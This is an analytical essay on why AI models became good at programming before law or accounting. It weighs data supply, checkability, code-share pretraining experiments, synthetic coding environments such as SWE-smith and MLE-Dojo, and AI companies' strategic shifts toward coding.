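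Most professional programming is private as well. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a collection of industrial code, notes that the well-known code datasets come entirely from public repositories, so they leave out companies' private code. But private code is the same kind of thing as public code. A company's invoicing program may depend on a free library for handling dates, and its programmers use the same languages, tools and testing habits as those who write public code. In law, published judgments are a different kind of document from legal advice, so training on every judgment would still give a model very few examples of advice.

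This comparison favours supply as an explanation only because programmers chose to work in public. Other professions may have just as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, about twice their central estimate for the indexed web, but they doubt that developers could use much of it because of privacy, legal and quality problems. A law firm's files would raise severe privacy and legal problems too, though their quality would be much higher.

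### Why code suits language models, and the checkability argument

Karpathy gave his reasons why code came first in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Programming has always worked through text, which language models are built to process, and there is a lot of data. Programmers had also already made tools that an agent can plug into, such as editors and programs that display a "diff", the exact lines that differ between two versions. A person can use a diff to quickly see what the agent changed. Karpathy contrasted this with slides, which are visual and had no standard tool for showing a diff.

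Some of these reasons concern supply, and others concern difficulty. The lack of a diff tool for slides is a supply problem, because a company could pay to have one built. The difficulty of judging whether a diagram looks right on a page would remain, because that judgment is part of the task itself.

Patel objected that models also did badly on text-only jobs. He had tried to get them to rewrite transcripts and pick out good clips. Andy Matuschak had tried everything he could think of, including extra training on examples, to make models write good flashcard questions, and was never satisfied. Karpathy partly conceded the point. He suggested that code is more structured and ordinary text less predictable, but added, "I don't know that I have a very good answer." These are anecdotes about older models, but they count against the idea that models became good at code first simply because it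 is text.

The flashcard example suggests another explanation, that code is easier to check. A program can test a date library in a fraction of a second, but whether a flashcard is good depends on whether somebody remembers the material months later, and on Matuschak's taste. The AI researcher Jason Wei coined the term "verifier's law" for the idea that the easier a task is to check, the more easily AI learns it. Quick checks let a model make thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning and learn from each score. They also let developers have models write new training examples and throw away the wrong ones. Villalobos and colleagues found that training on such synthetic data had shown much promise in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is relatively easy, but thought it less clear that it would work for ordinary language.

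Automatic checking can make up for a shortage of human examples in some fields, though not in all. AlphaZero, a program for chess and similar games, learned by playing against itself. Villalobos and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. In these fields the rules are short and exact, so a computer can produce unlimited practice and score it correctly.

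Karpathy has described working at OpenAI, years before the current language models, on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages and received rewards for completing tasks. The tasks could be scored, but an agent that clicks and types at random almost never completes a form, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. By contrast, two chess players who move at random always reach the end of a game, and although most of their games are draws, each wins often enough to learn from. Karpathy thinks the web agent lacked what pretraining now provides, and he notes that people now build computer-using agents on top of language models. Checking can therefore improve an ability that a model already has to some degree, and for open-ended work that initial ability has come from large amounts of existing text.

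Rare programming languages offer a closer comparison, because a computer can run a program in Lua or Julia as easily as one in Python. The version 2 training set had 192 gigabytes of Python code, 15 of Lua and less than 2 of Julia. To help with the shortage, Lozhkov and colleagues included a dataset of more than 200,000 examples in Lua, Racket and OCaml, made by automatically translating Python functions and using tests to confirm that the translations worked. Quick checking made up for scarce data in this case, but the examples came from Python, for which data was plentiful.

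Accounting is partly checkable too. A program can confirm that a ledger balances, but a ledger can balance even when a repair bill is recorded as an investment. Catching that error takes either an accountant or many correctly classified entries, and most ledgers that contain them are private. If a developer obtained enough of them, training a model to do accounting might be as easy as training it to do much of programming, so AI's current lag in accounting is only weak evidence that accounting is harder.

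### What the record of AI research leaves out

Some AI research can be checked by the score at the end of a training run. This works for machine-learning engineering, where the aim is often to make a model faster without making it worse. But the score can take weeks and a lot of computing power to produce, and it measures only the experiment that somebody ran. Judging whether that was the right experiment would require knowing what the alternatives would have produced.

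The public record contains little about the options that researchers tried or considered but did not choose. This is true even of the StarCoder2 report, which is otherwise unusually open. Lozhkov and colleagues mention that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens did not improve performance in preliminary experiments, but give no scores for those runs alongside the remark. They considered several ways of ordering the files within a repository and chose a random order, which they report in a single sentence. They trained relatively small models on far more tokens than a standard formula recommends for the computing power, and a reader cannot tell which other runs they gave up for this. Their middle-sized model was weaker for its size than the smaller and larger ones, and they say they do not know why.

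A model trained on thousands of research reports would learn what successful researchers write once they have finished, but comparatively little about how they decided what to do next or recognised that an idea was not working. Filtering strengthens this bias, because a collection that keeps only approved or merged pull requests drops most of the rejected proposals, along with the reviewers' reasons for rejecting them.

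Of the three parts of AI research, programming has the most public data. Much of machine-learning engineering is code, so this data is useful there too, but the hardest parts depend on hardware and records that outsiders never see. Research judgement has the least public data and takes the longest to check.

### Whether private records fill the gap

AI companies have many of the missing records. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* mentions the private history of their code. The companies also have the settings and results of unpublished experiments, the messages in which staff argued about them, and requests for computing power with the replies. All of this counts as supply here because the companies produce it to do research. But normally only the company that produced the records can use them, so the same skill may have plentiful data at one lab and very little at a university.

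As a rough estimate, if 2,000 researchers each wrote 5,000 words of notes, messages and comments a day for 250 days a year, they would produce 2.5 billion words a year, or about 3 billion tokens. That is a tenth as much text as the arXiv papers in the table and less than a thousandth as much as the new Stack. It would still be valuable because it would all be about AI research and would include the failures. Automatic logs from training runs would add far more, but most of it would be columns of numbers.

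Labs can expand this record only so far by spending money. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including training environments, and argues that better data may explain most of the improvement in AI software that people credit to better algorithms. A lab can pay experienced engineers to write new tasks with reliable scorers, but it can't easily buy a rival's archive of abandoned experiments. Staff who write down their reasoning for a model to learn from may also explain themselves differently than they would when trying to persuade a colleague.

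Private records, like published ones, don't show whether a rejected idea would have worked. If a team dropped an idea in March to save chips for another project, the record shows the decision and perhaps the reasons, but it has nothing like the date library's existing tests, which could show that the volunteer's first repair was wrong. A lab could find out how good such decisions are by running a sample of its rejected experiments and comparing the results with its researchers' predictions. It could do this thousands of times for experiments that take an hour on a few chips, but hardly once for a training run that occupies most of the company's chips for months. Good judgement saves the most computing time in decisions about those large runs.

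## Training experiments that add code or coding tasks

Training experiments can show how much difference code makes to a model, while token counts show only how much code developers could use. Researchers train two models in the same way except for the data, or give one of them extra practice, and then test both on the same problems. These experiments are the nearest thing to causal evidence about why models learned to program so early.

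The experiments can also measure how far coding skill transfers to other work, which matters for judging how much of programming's lead over that work comes from companies' focus on it.

### Codex and what came after it

Chen and colleagues made Codex by training models from the GPT-3 family further on public Python code, for a total of 100 billion tokens. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, or weights. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems they had written by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, whereas GPT-3 had solved none.

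Part of that gain could come from additional training on any kind of data, because Codex was trained on 100 billion more tokens than GPT-3. But the kind of data mattered more than model size. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems, while a GPT-3 model 40 times as large, trained on very little code, solved none. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from another group, was trained on a general text collection that was about 8% code and solved 11.4%.

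Chen and colleagues were surprised that GPT-3's earlier training on ordinary text did not make Codex more accurate. Models trained from scratch on code alone did as well, although they took longer to train. For writing short functions, models could apparently learn nearly everything they needed from code. General text probably matters more for repairing a program from a customer's complaint, which takes more reading.

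Chen and colleagues also measured how much a reliable check helps. They had Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct stand-alone functions, write 100 programs for each problem. The program that the model rated most probable was correct for 44.5% of the problems. When they used the tests to choose from the same 100 programs, they found a correct one for 77.5%, a gain of 33 percentage points.

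Models have since reached the top of HumanEval and similar tests of single functions, which *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) describes as saturated. The model used in that paper, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 76.2% of an extended HumanEval at the first attempt, before any special training. Researchers have moved on to SWE-bench, particularly SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of its real software problems that people have checked. As Reed pointed out, passing its tests does not guarantee a usable repair, so its scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much real work they could do.

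### The share of code in pretraining

Codex was made by training an existing model further on code. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, instead trained six 470-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the tokens, and general text made up the rest. The model trained without code scored zero on coding tests. Scores rose steadily with the share of code, and the code-only model scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code.

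Adding code had mixed effects on other skills. On 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, such as completing a sentence sensibly, the model with 25% code did best, but only by 3.4% relative to the model with none, which would turn a score of 50 into 51.7. The code-only model did 18.3% worse than the model with none. Knowledge of facts declined as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. This isn't surprising, since code contains little information about subjects such as history.

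The order of training also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues trained another model on equal amounts of code and text, then continued with text that included only 10% code. It beat a text-only model by 8.2% on language reasoning and about 4% on facts. But it was weaker at programming, and a model trained on equal amounts throughout scored 46.7% higher on the coding tests. This trade-off grew when they repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

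When the number of training tokens is fixed, adding code means removing text, so a drop in general knowledge could come from the missing text rather than from the code itself. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used two designs to separate these effects. In the first, every model saw 132 billion tokens, of which up to 90% were code. In the second, every model saw 132 billion tokens of ordinary text, and some also saw up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on the same larger totals. Each model had 374 million parameters, and they trained five models on each mixture to average out chance.

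Code helped on tasks with a formal structure. One was translating sentences like "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical notation. On the hardest cases, with a simplified version of the notation, the fitted trend implied a gain of about 15 percentage points from a training mixture with no code to one that is all code. Petty and colleagues found that the models had become better at working out who did what to whom but had hardly improved at closing brackets, which was another possible explanation for the gain. Multiplying long numbers also improved, with the best results at 40 to 50% code when the total amount of training data was fixed.

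Models trained on more code were worse at other tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, identifying the common root of several words, recognising what a speaker implied, and answering general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses appeared even when the code was added to the full amount of text, which suggests that missing text was not the whole cause. Across the non-coding tasks in a large collection, more code made the scores more uneven and raised the upper end. On the multiple-choice tests, when the total amount of training data was fixed, the average score didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

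The largest of these experiments found that adding code to the training data made models worse at mathematics. For *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds the size of the Llama 3 training set, and trained models with and without its pure code. The models trained with code were much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on average across mathematics tests. The loss was negligible on simple school problems and severe on hard ones, reaching 47% on a set of olympiad problems. Scores on two tests of common sense fell by a little over 2%.

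Those figures overstate the harm from code itself. Zhao and colleagues replaced the code they removed with more of everything else, including mathematics. They put the usual share of code in the training data of general-purpose models at 10 to 30%. If their corpus was typical, the model without code saw 11 to 43% more mathematical text than the model with it, which alone should raise its mathematics scores. The experiment measures what a developer gives up by choosing code over the rest of the mixture, which is roughly the choice a company faces.

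Differing definitions of code explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Zhao and colleagues counted only programs, without comments or explanations, and kept mixed material such as worked problems with code in both versions of the corpus. Aryabumi and colleagues included web pages and formatted documents in some of their code data, which contain plenty of ordinary knowledge. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning gains others credited to code may come largely from text that lays out its steps. To test this, they used a program that recognises code-like structure to find mathematical texts with explicit steps, and replaced some of their other mathematical data with those texts. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%.

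Two broader comparisons give mixed results. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) tested mixtures with 25, 35 and 45% code and found that the effects varied greatly even between tests of the same kind, and that several reversed when the model size changed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from existing models and estimates that the best share of code for reasoning in ordinary language is 15 to 25%.

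None of this casts doubt on the gain in programming ability itself. The supply of code made that gain possible, and developers decided how much code to train on. Code made up 4.5% of the training mixture for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi and colleagues.

### How a repository becomes a training environment

After pretraining on code teaches a model what programs look like, practice in training environments teaches it to complete coding tasks. SWE-bench builds its environments by finding old pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the tests, then rebuilding each project as it was at that time. Few pull requests qualify, and each one takes a lot of manual work to set up. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead got a project running first and then created many faults in it.

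The date library from the previous section shows how this works:

1. An AI agent downloads the library, installs it and runs its tests. A person confirms the instructions and checks that more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. A program or a language model damages the code. It might delete the lines that return the last day of a short month, so that a month after 31 January becomes 3 March again.
3. The tests run on the damaged version. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the fault becomes a task. If every test still passes, nobody could score a repair, so the fault is useless.
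4. A language model reads the fault and the failing test, and writes a complaint in the style of a GitHub issue.
5. The model in training receives the complaint and the damaged library. It searches the files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a repair or reaches a limit.
6. The tests run again. If the failing tests now pass and the others still do, the attempt counts as a success.

The last step can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. It can also select examples for imitation, in which a stronger model attempts the tasks and the developer trains a weaker model on the attempts that passed.

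Yang and colleagues created coding tasks by damaging existing code. They asked a language model to insert subtle errors or to rewrite functions from their descriptions, and the rewriting often introduced faults by accident. A simple program removed loops or swapped operators. They also had a model undo old pull requests, and they combined small faults into bigger ones. About half of the damaged versions broke a test. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects. The computing cost about $1,360, or less than three cents a task, and the work took one person 20 hours. Mechanize, by contrast, describes an engineer spending a week on one environment. Yang and colleagues' tasks were so cheap because volunteers had already written the projects and, more importantly, the tests.

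Yang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models attempt the tasks, then selected 5,016 successful runs. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters that already specialised in code, to imitate these runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%. The training tasks excluded the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses, so the model had to repair software it had not practised on. In a separate trial, training on only 500 successful runs produced a score of 28.2%.

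Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning without running any tests. They collected about 11 million pull requests from GitHub, also excluding the SWE-bench projects, and picked out high-quality bug fixes. Their model received the issue and the relevant files and wrote a repair. A program then gave a reward between 0 and 1 for the repair's similarity to the change the project had accepted, or −1 if the repair was in the wrong format. The model made about 820,000 attempts over 1,600 training steps.

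This reward is crude because, as Wei and colleagues admit, a correct repair written differently from the original earns little. The trained Llama model still reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 500 candidate repairs for each problem and used its own tests to help choose one. So a developer with enough finished work can train a model on it even without an automatic test. In principle, the same method could reward a model for drafting a clause like the one a law firm finally used. But Wei and colleagues could choose from millions of public pairs of problems and accepted answers, and law has no comparable public data.

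Some of the improvement had little to do with programming. In a simpler comparison, each model got one attempt and was told which files to repair. The original Llama model solved 5.4% of the problems, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 34.8%. But the original formatted its answers correctly only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the trained model, so learning to submit usable answers accounted for much of the gain. Among correctly formatted answers, about 44% of the original's repairs were right, compared with about 36% of the trained model's. That doesn't mean training made the model worse at repairs, because the original may have managed the format mainly on easier problems. A third version, trained by imitation, got the format right as often as the reinforcement learning version but solved only 29.6% of the problems, so reinforcement learning did add some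 skill at repairs.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training an open model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on a large set of real software tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. In its controlled comparisons of older task sets, SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, a set of real tasks about a twentieth the size of SWE-smith, which suggests that models learn more from real faults than from invented ones. Yang and colleagues had found a smaller difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reversed pull requests reached 9.2%, and one trained on functions that a language model had rewritten reached 8.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Inexpensive synthetic tasks can greatly improve a model, but the best result among these open models came from training on real tasks drawn from public records.

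### Practice in machine-learning engineering

Developers can also build training environments for machine-learning engineering, but they have far fewer tasks to start from. The main source is Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. A contestant might receive thousands of school essays with their marks, train a model on them, and predict the marks for essays whose marks are hidden. The competition's scoring rule measures how good the predictions are.

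*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 200 Kaggle competitions into environments, with 150 for training and 50 for testing. Where Kaggle had not released the answers, the researchers held back part of the labelled data as a test set. Each environment gives an agent the competition's description and data, lets it run code and see the errors, and compares its score with human contestants' results. The researchers tested eight leading models of the time, which improved their solutions over repeated attempts but struggled with long tasks and complicated errors.

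The training part of MLE-Dojo is much smaller than task sets for ordinary programming, such as SWE-smith, which has more than 300 times as many tasks. Qiang and colleagues, who built MLE-Dojo, explain that a software task needs only a working copy of the code and can come straight from a GitHub issue. A machine-learning task also needs a suitable dataset, which somebody has to collect and prepare, and it uses more storage and computing power.

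Reinforcement learning on such tasks is correspondingly smaller in scale. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes a training run on 134 competitions from MLE-Dojo, excluding the 68 that also appear in MLE-bench, a standard test of machine-learning engineering. The model made 25,600 attempts, one thirty-second as many as in Wei and colleagues' training run. It returned to each competition about 24 times, which makes it more likely to learn the particular competitions instead of the general skill. The full MLE-bench is so expensive to run that researchers often use a selection of 22 tasks.

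Even small models have improved with this practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) compares a trained model of only 3 billion parameters with much larger models that received prompts but no such training, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. The small model had the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks. On an essay-marking task, its score rose from 0.331 to 0.746, close to Claude's 0.794. But the comparison counted the best of the small model's 128 attempts, and the solutions seem to come from training on the same tasks. The result therefore shows that a small model can find a good solution through long practice, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new task.

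Later work also rewards models for running experiments quickly, which brings the training closer to the work of an AI company. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final score, so a slow experiment gets the same reward as a quick one that scores equally well. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also counts the time each solution takes. With a model of 4 billion parameters, this improved the average result on the 22 MLE-bench tasks by 19.2% over ordinary reinforcement learning, once the tasks with the largest and smallest gains were excluded. The improvement was 85.7% on NanoGPT, a task of training a small language model quickly. In one example, the model rewrote part of the training program to run faster on the chip and changed how quickly learning starts, which let the language model reach its target sooner. This is real machine-learning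 engineering, though on a tiny scale and with a target the model did not set.

Researchers are trying to create more tasks for training. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes artificial tasks so that models can practise on many of them. *MLExpert* (2026) and *Sage-A1.5* (2026) both describe a "Kaggle-MLE Factory", in which several AI agents select past competitions, prepare the data, hide the answers, write the scorer and repair whatever fails, before people review the tasks. *Sage-A1.5* adds experiments based on scientific papers. These projects copy what worked for ordinary programming, but Kaggle's archive of competitions is much smaller than GitHub. Kaggle organisers also choose the question and the measure of success in advance, so the competitions leave out the decision that Owen's interviewees thought so important.

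### Transfer beyond coding

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer from coding tasks. Their reinforcement learning used nothing except repairs to software. Afterwards they tested the model on other skills, alongside the original Llama model and the version trained by imitation on repairs, other coding examples and general conversation. The scores are percentages:

| Skill and test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
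|---|---|---|---|
| Writing single functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| Working out the inputs or outputs of code (CRUXEval, two versions) | 60.5 and 61.9 | 68.4 and 75.1 | 71.6 and 75.5 |
| Mathematics, answer in the requested format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, other formats accepted (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
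| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The biggest gains, of 11 to 14 points, were in following what a piece of code does, which is close to the skill the model had practised. The mathematics score rose by 10.5 points, but by only 2.8 when the scorer also accepted correct answers in another format. Scores on questions from many subjects hardly changed. Wei and colleagues list library use among the skills that improved, but their scores for it did not change. Imitation training improved the reading of code and lowered most of the other scores.

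The positive results still deserve weight, because a model that had practised only software repairs became somewhat better at mathematics. Wei and colleagues think it learned general habits, such as questioning its first assumption and splitting a problem into parts. If so, practice on mathematics might have taught the same habits, but they did not test this. The result is at least as much evidence that practice in reasoning transfers to other tasks as that practice on code does.

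Transfer also works in the other direction, from mathematics to code. When Zhao and colleagues included mathematical text in pretraining, scores rose by 37.11% on one set of competitive programming problems and by 11.26% on another, although scores on two tests of simpler coding skills fell. Some of the progress in programming may therefore be a by-product of companies' work on mathematics, another field where answers can be checked quickly.

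None of these experiments tested office work, such as reconciling accounts, drafting a contract or preparing a client's file. The closest is a trial in which Aryabumi and colleagues gave their small models 200 open-ended requests unrelated to code and had another language model judge the answers. The models trained on code had a win rate against the text-only model that was 6.6 percentage points higher than their loss rate. This is encouraging for everyday writing, but the judge came from the researchers' own company, and the requests were single questions rather than whole jobs. The skills that suffered in the tests by Petty and colleagues, knowledge of facts and the fine points of language, are ones office work uses constantly.

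Even modest transfer from coding to law would matter over several years. In case A of the earlier model, if a tenth of the effort on coding also improved law, AI would master law after 7.5 years instead of 12. The existing experiments didn't measure transfer to legal work, so we can't tell from them whether the fraction is a tenth or zero.

### From small open models to frontier ones

Companies seldom publish experiments on their largest models, so most of this evidence comes from far smaller ones. The effect of code on programming is the safest to extend to frontier models, because it is large and appears in models from 300 million parameters upwards, under several kinds of training. Transfer to other tasks is harder to extrapolate. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same general pattern at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues saw similar trade-offs at 1 billion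 and 5 billion, but *The Magic Correlations* found that the effects on some tests reversed with model size.

*SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that software agents improved as they trained on more example runs, and that larger models gained more from each increase. If this holds for frontier models, experiments on small models underestimate how much companies gain from buying or building training environments.

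Other differences make small-model experiments overstate the gains a frontier model would get. Small models often start with basic problems, such as Llama's trouble with the answer format, and fixing these produces large early gains that a frontier model would not repeat. Small models can also close part of the gap quickly by imitating stronger ones. SWE-smith trained a 32-billion-parameter model mostly on example runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet using the same agent software. The company with the strongest model has no stronger model to imitate, so it depends more on reinforcement learning and on tasks whose answers a program can check.

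## What happened when companies changed their focus

AI companies have changed their priorities several times since 2024. Each change is a rough experiment, without controls, on models far larger than those in published training studies. When two companies train for the same skill, its intrinsic difficulty and the public supply of code are the same for both. If one company pulls ahead, the most likely reasons are its effort, its private data and its competence at training. These cases therefore give evidence about effort, but they can't explain why coding came before law at every company.

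### Anthropic's early emphasis on coding

*The Trillion-Dollar Question*, a summary of a press article on how Anthropic took the lead in coding, dates that lead to the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An October 2024 update brought particularly strong gains in agentic coding and tool use. By the end of that year, engineers who build with AI preferred Claude to other models, according to the podcast page *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents*.

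Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, attributes Anthropic's success to its focus. In a June 2026 article by 許家華 for the Chinese-language financial site cnyes, he says that Anthropic saw that programming was central to improving models and put heavy resources into it first, while other companies turned to images and video. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, also says that Anthropic pursued far fewer projects than OpenAI and deliberately stayed out of audio, image and video generation. Neither article gives a budget or the date of the decision, so the size of the extra effort is hard to judge.

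Other things changed too. *The Trillion-Dollar Question* attributes the lead to training on AI feedback, better tool use and better adherence to long instructions, all of which would help an agent with many kinds of work. It adds that Claude Code gives Anthropic detailed data on how developers work. A modest lead could then grow, because a better coding model attracts more programmers, and their use of it provides training data for the next one.

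On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei described code as an early sign of what will happen everywhere else, on "the same exponential" but moving faster. His host, John Collison, added that engineers are used to adopting new tools, a reason for code's lead that is unrelated to how models are trained.

There is still a fairly strong case that effort mattered. OpenAI and Google could train on the same public code, and OpenAI had been building code models since 2021 but did not stay ahead of a company that concentrated on coding later.

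### OpenAI narrows its range

In 2025 OpenAI released the video generator Sora and the web browser Atlas, added shopping features to ChatGPT and announced a hardware device. Altman compared this to "betting on a series of startups". The Decoder reported that current and former employees described a lack of focus, with computing power often moving between teams at short notice.

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that the company could not let "side quests" distract it and would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". By April OpenAI had abandoned the Sora app. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told the Associated Press that the company needed to keep enough computing power for its next model. Sora was fairly easy to give up because the app had stopped growing after briefly topping Apple's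 download chart. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power the closure freed.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was already catching up by then. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimates that it had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026, two months before Simo's speech. Simo described the same order of events when she wrote that a company should double down once new bets start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex". So the reorganisation was partly a response to progress in coding and can't have caused the earlier gains. User numbers are an indirect measure of a model's skill, because they also depend on price and on how many people already use the company's other products.

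OpenAI has kept pace since the refocus. In late 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities appear to have been OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, judging by a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But OpenAI's computing budget for research was also growing quickly. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, so OpenAI could have expected better models even without closing its video app.

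Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, conceded in an April memo that Anthropic's focus on coding had given it "an early wedge". She argued that OpenAI would have the advantage as AI use spread beyond software developers and OpenAI built enough computing capacity. She was writing to encourage her staff, but her account implies that focus gives a company a head start that a larger competitor can later erode.

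### What GPT-5.2 gave up

OpenAI had favoured coding in its training before it reorganised its products. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Users soon complained that the new model's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read". Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that Altman agreed at a town hall for developers that OpenAI had "screwed that up". He said the company had decided, "for good reason", to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Avenue Z, a marketing agency, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

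The favoured skills improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs in four programming languages, rose from 50.8% for GPT-5.1 to 55.6% for GPT-5.2, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 76.3% to 80.0%. None of the reported tests is devoted to prose quality, so the size of the loss in prose quality is unknown. OpenAI had even described the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, as better at technical writing.

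If Altman's account is right, improving a model's coding did not also improve its prose, even at a company with billions of dollars to spend. A company that could improve every skill at once would have no reason to choose which ones to focus on, and the order in which skills arrived would depend much more on data and difficulty.

"Bandwidth" could mean staff and computing time, in which case OpenAI could have fixed the shortage by hiring or waiting, or it could mean the capacity of the model itself. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* reports that engineers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a specialised coding model called Composer on the theory that a model's weights have finite capacity. They reasoned that a model that handles only software engineering can do it better. If they are right, a model trained harder on code might write worse however many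 people worked on its prose.

Competition may also have left less time for polishing. Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, though Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red, according to Kahn (2025) in Fortune. It is also more comfortable for a chief executive to say that the company chose to neglect something than to say that it tried and failed.

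### Google tries to close the gap

In April 2026 Mint, citing The Information, reported that Google was assembling a "coding strike team" to close its gap with Anthropic, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved. Google's stated aim was to move towards an "AI takeoff", in which systems increasingly write their own code and improve themselves, rather than only to sell coding tools.

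A month later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the podcast Hard Fork that the company's models were very capable in text, voice, images and general reasoning (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). He said they were "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which the model uses tools and follows instructions through a long task. Within coding, Google was strong at producing the visible part of a website in one attempt and weak on long jobs in complicated codebases.

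Pichai mainly blamed a lack of data from developers, which he said mattered for coding. He said Google had no product to collect it, whereas Anthropic had Claude Code and a relationship with Cursor. The pattern of strengths fits this explanation. A web page written in one attempt resembles the finished code that anyone can download, while a long job in a large codebase involves false starts and corrections that mostly stay inside the tools programmers use.

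Microsoft's experience shows that having such a product isn't enough, because user data helps only a company that is willing and able to train on it. Programmers were using Copilot, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, years before Claude Code existed. But Claude Code and Cursor have been catching up with it. Copilot now offers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Microsoft has to decide whether to build a competitive model of its own.

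Pichai also mentioned timing. Each company trains its largest models on its own schedule, so a company that is a few months out of step can look behind and then suddenly look ahead. He said that 30 to 60 days in the field could seem like five years. This would make the gap partly a matter of timing, an explanation that favors Google but could well be true.

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash the day before the interview, and Pichai called it a big step forward in some of the areas where the company trailed. The release came only about a month after the reports of the new team, so the team had very little time to influence the model, which was probably already in training. Google engineers' use of Antigravity, the company's coding agent, was also doubling every week.

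The results since then are mixed. In May, Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* reported that the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow within a month, but Google shelved it, United Daily News reported in October 2026. Google was not among the apparent leaders on Epoch AI's index in late 2026. In September, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first on a test of investment banking tasks published by Mercor, a company that sells training data. Neither test measures coding alone, but nothing here suggests that a few months of extra effort put Google in the lead. Few companies have more money, chips or engineers, so the case counts against the idea that effort can quickly produce any skill.

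### Whether the skill was ready

All these pushes followed evidence that coding agents worked. Pichai said that all the leading companies had seen "an inflection point in coding" and were responding to it. Once Anthropic had succeeded, its rivals knew that the skill was achievable, roughly which products to build, and whose staff to hire. A later company's rapid progress therefore reflects both its own effort and the work Anthropic had already done.

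A model is ready to learn a task through reinforcement learning when it already succeeds at it occasionally. It learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, it learns nothing from that task. Several people Epoch AI interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solved at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%, so it can learn from roughly one task in sixteen. If better pretraining raises the chance per attempt to 2%, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, and the model can learn from nearly three tasks in four. The same tasks, staff and budget would have achieved very little before pretraining improved.

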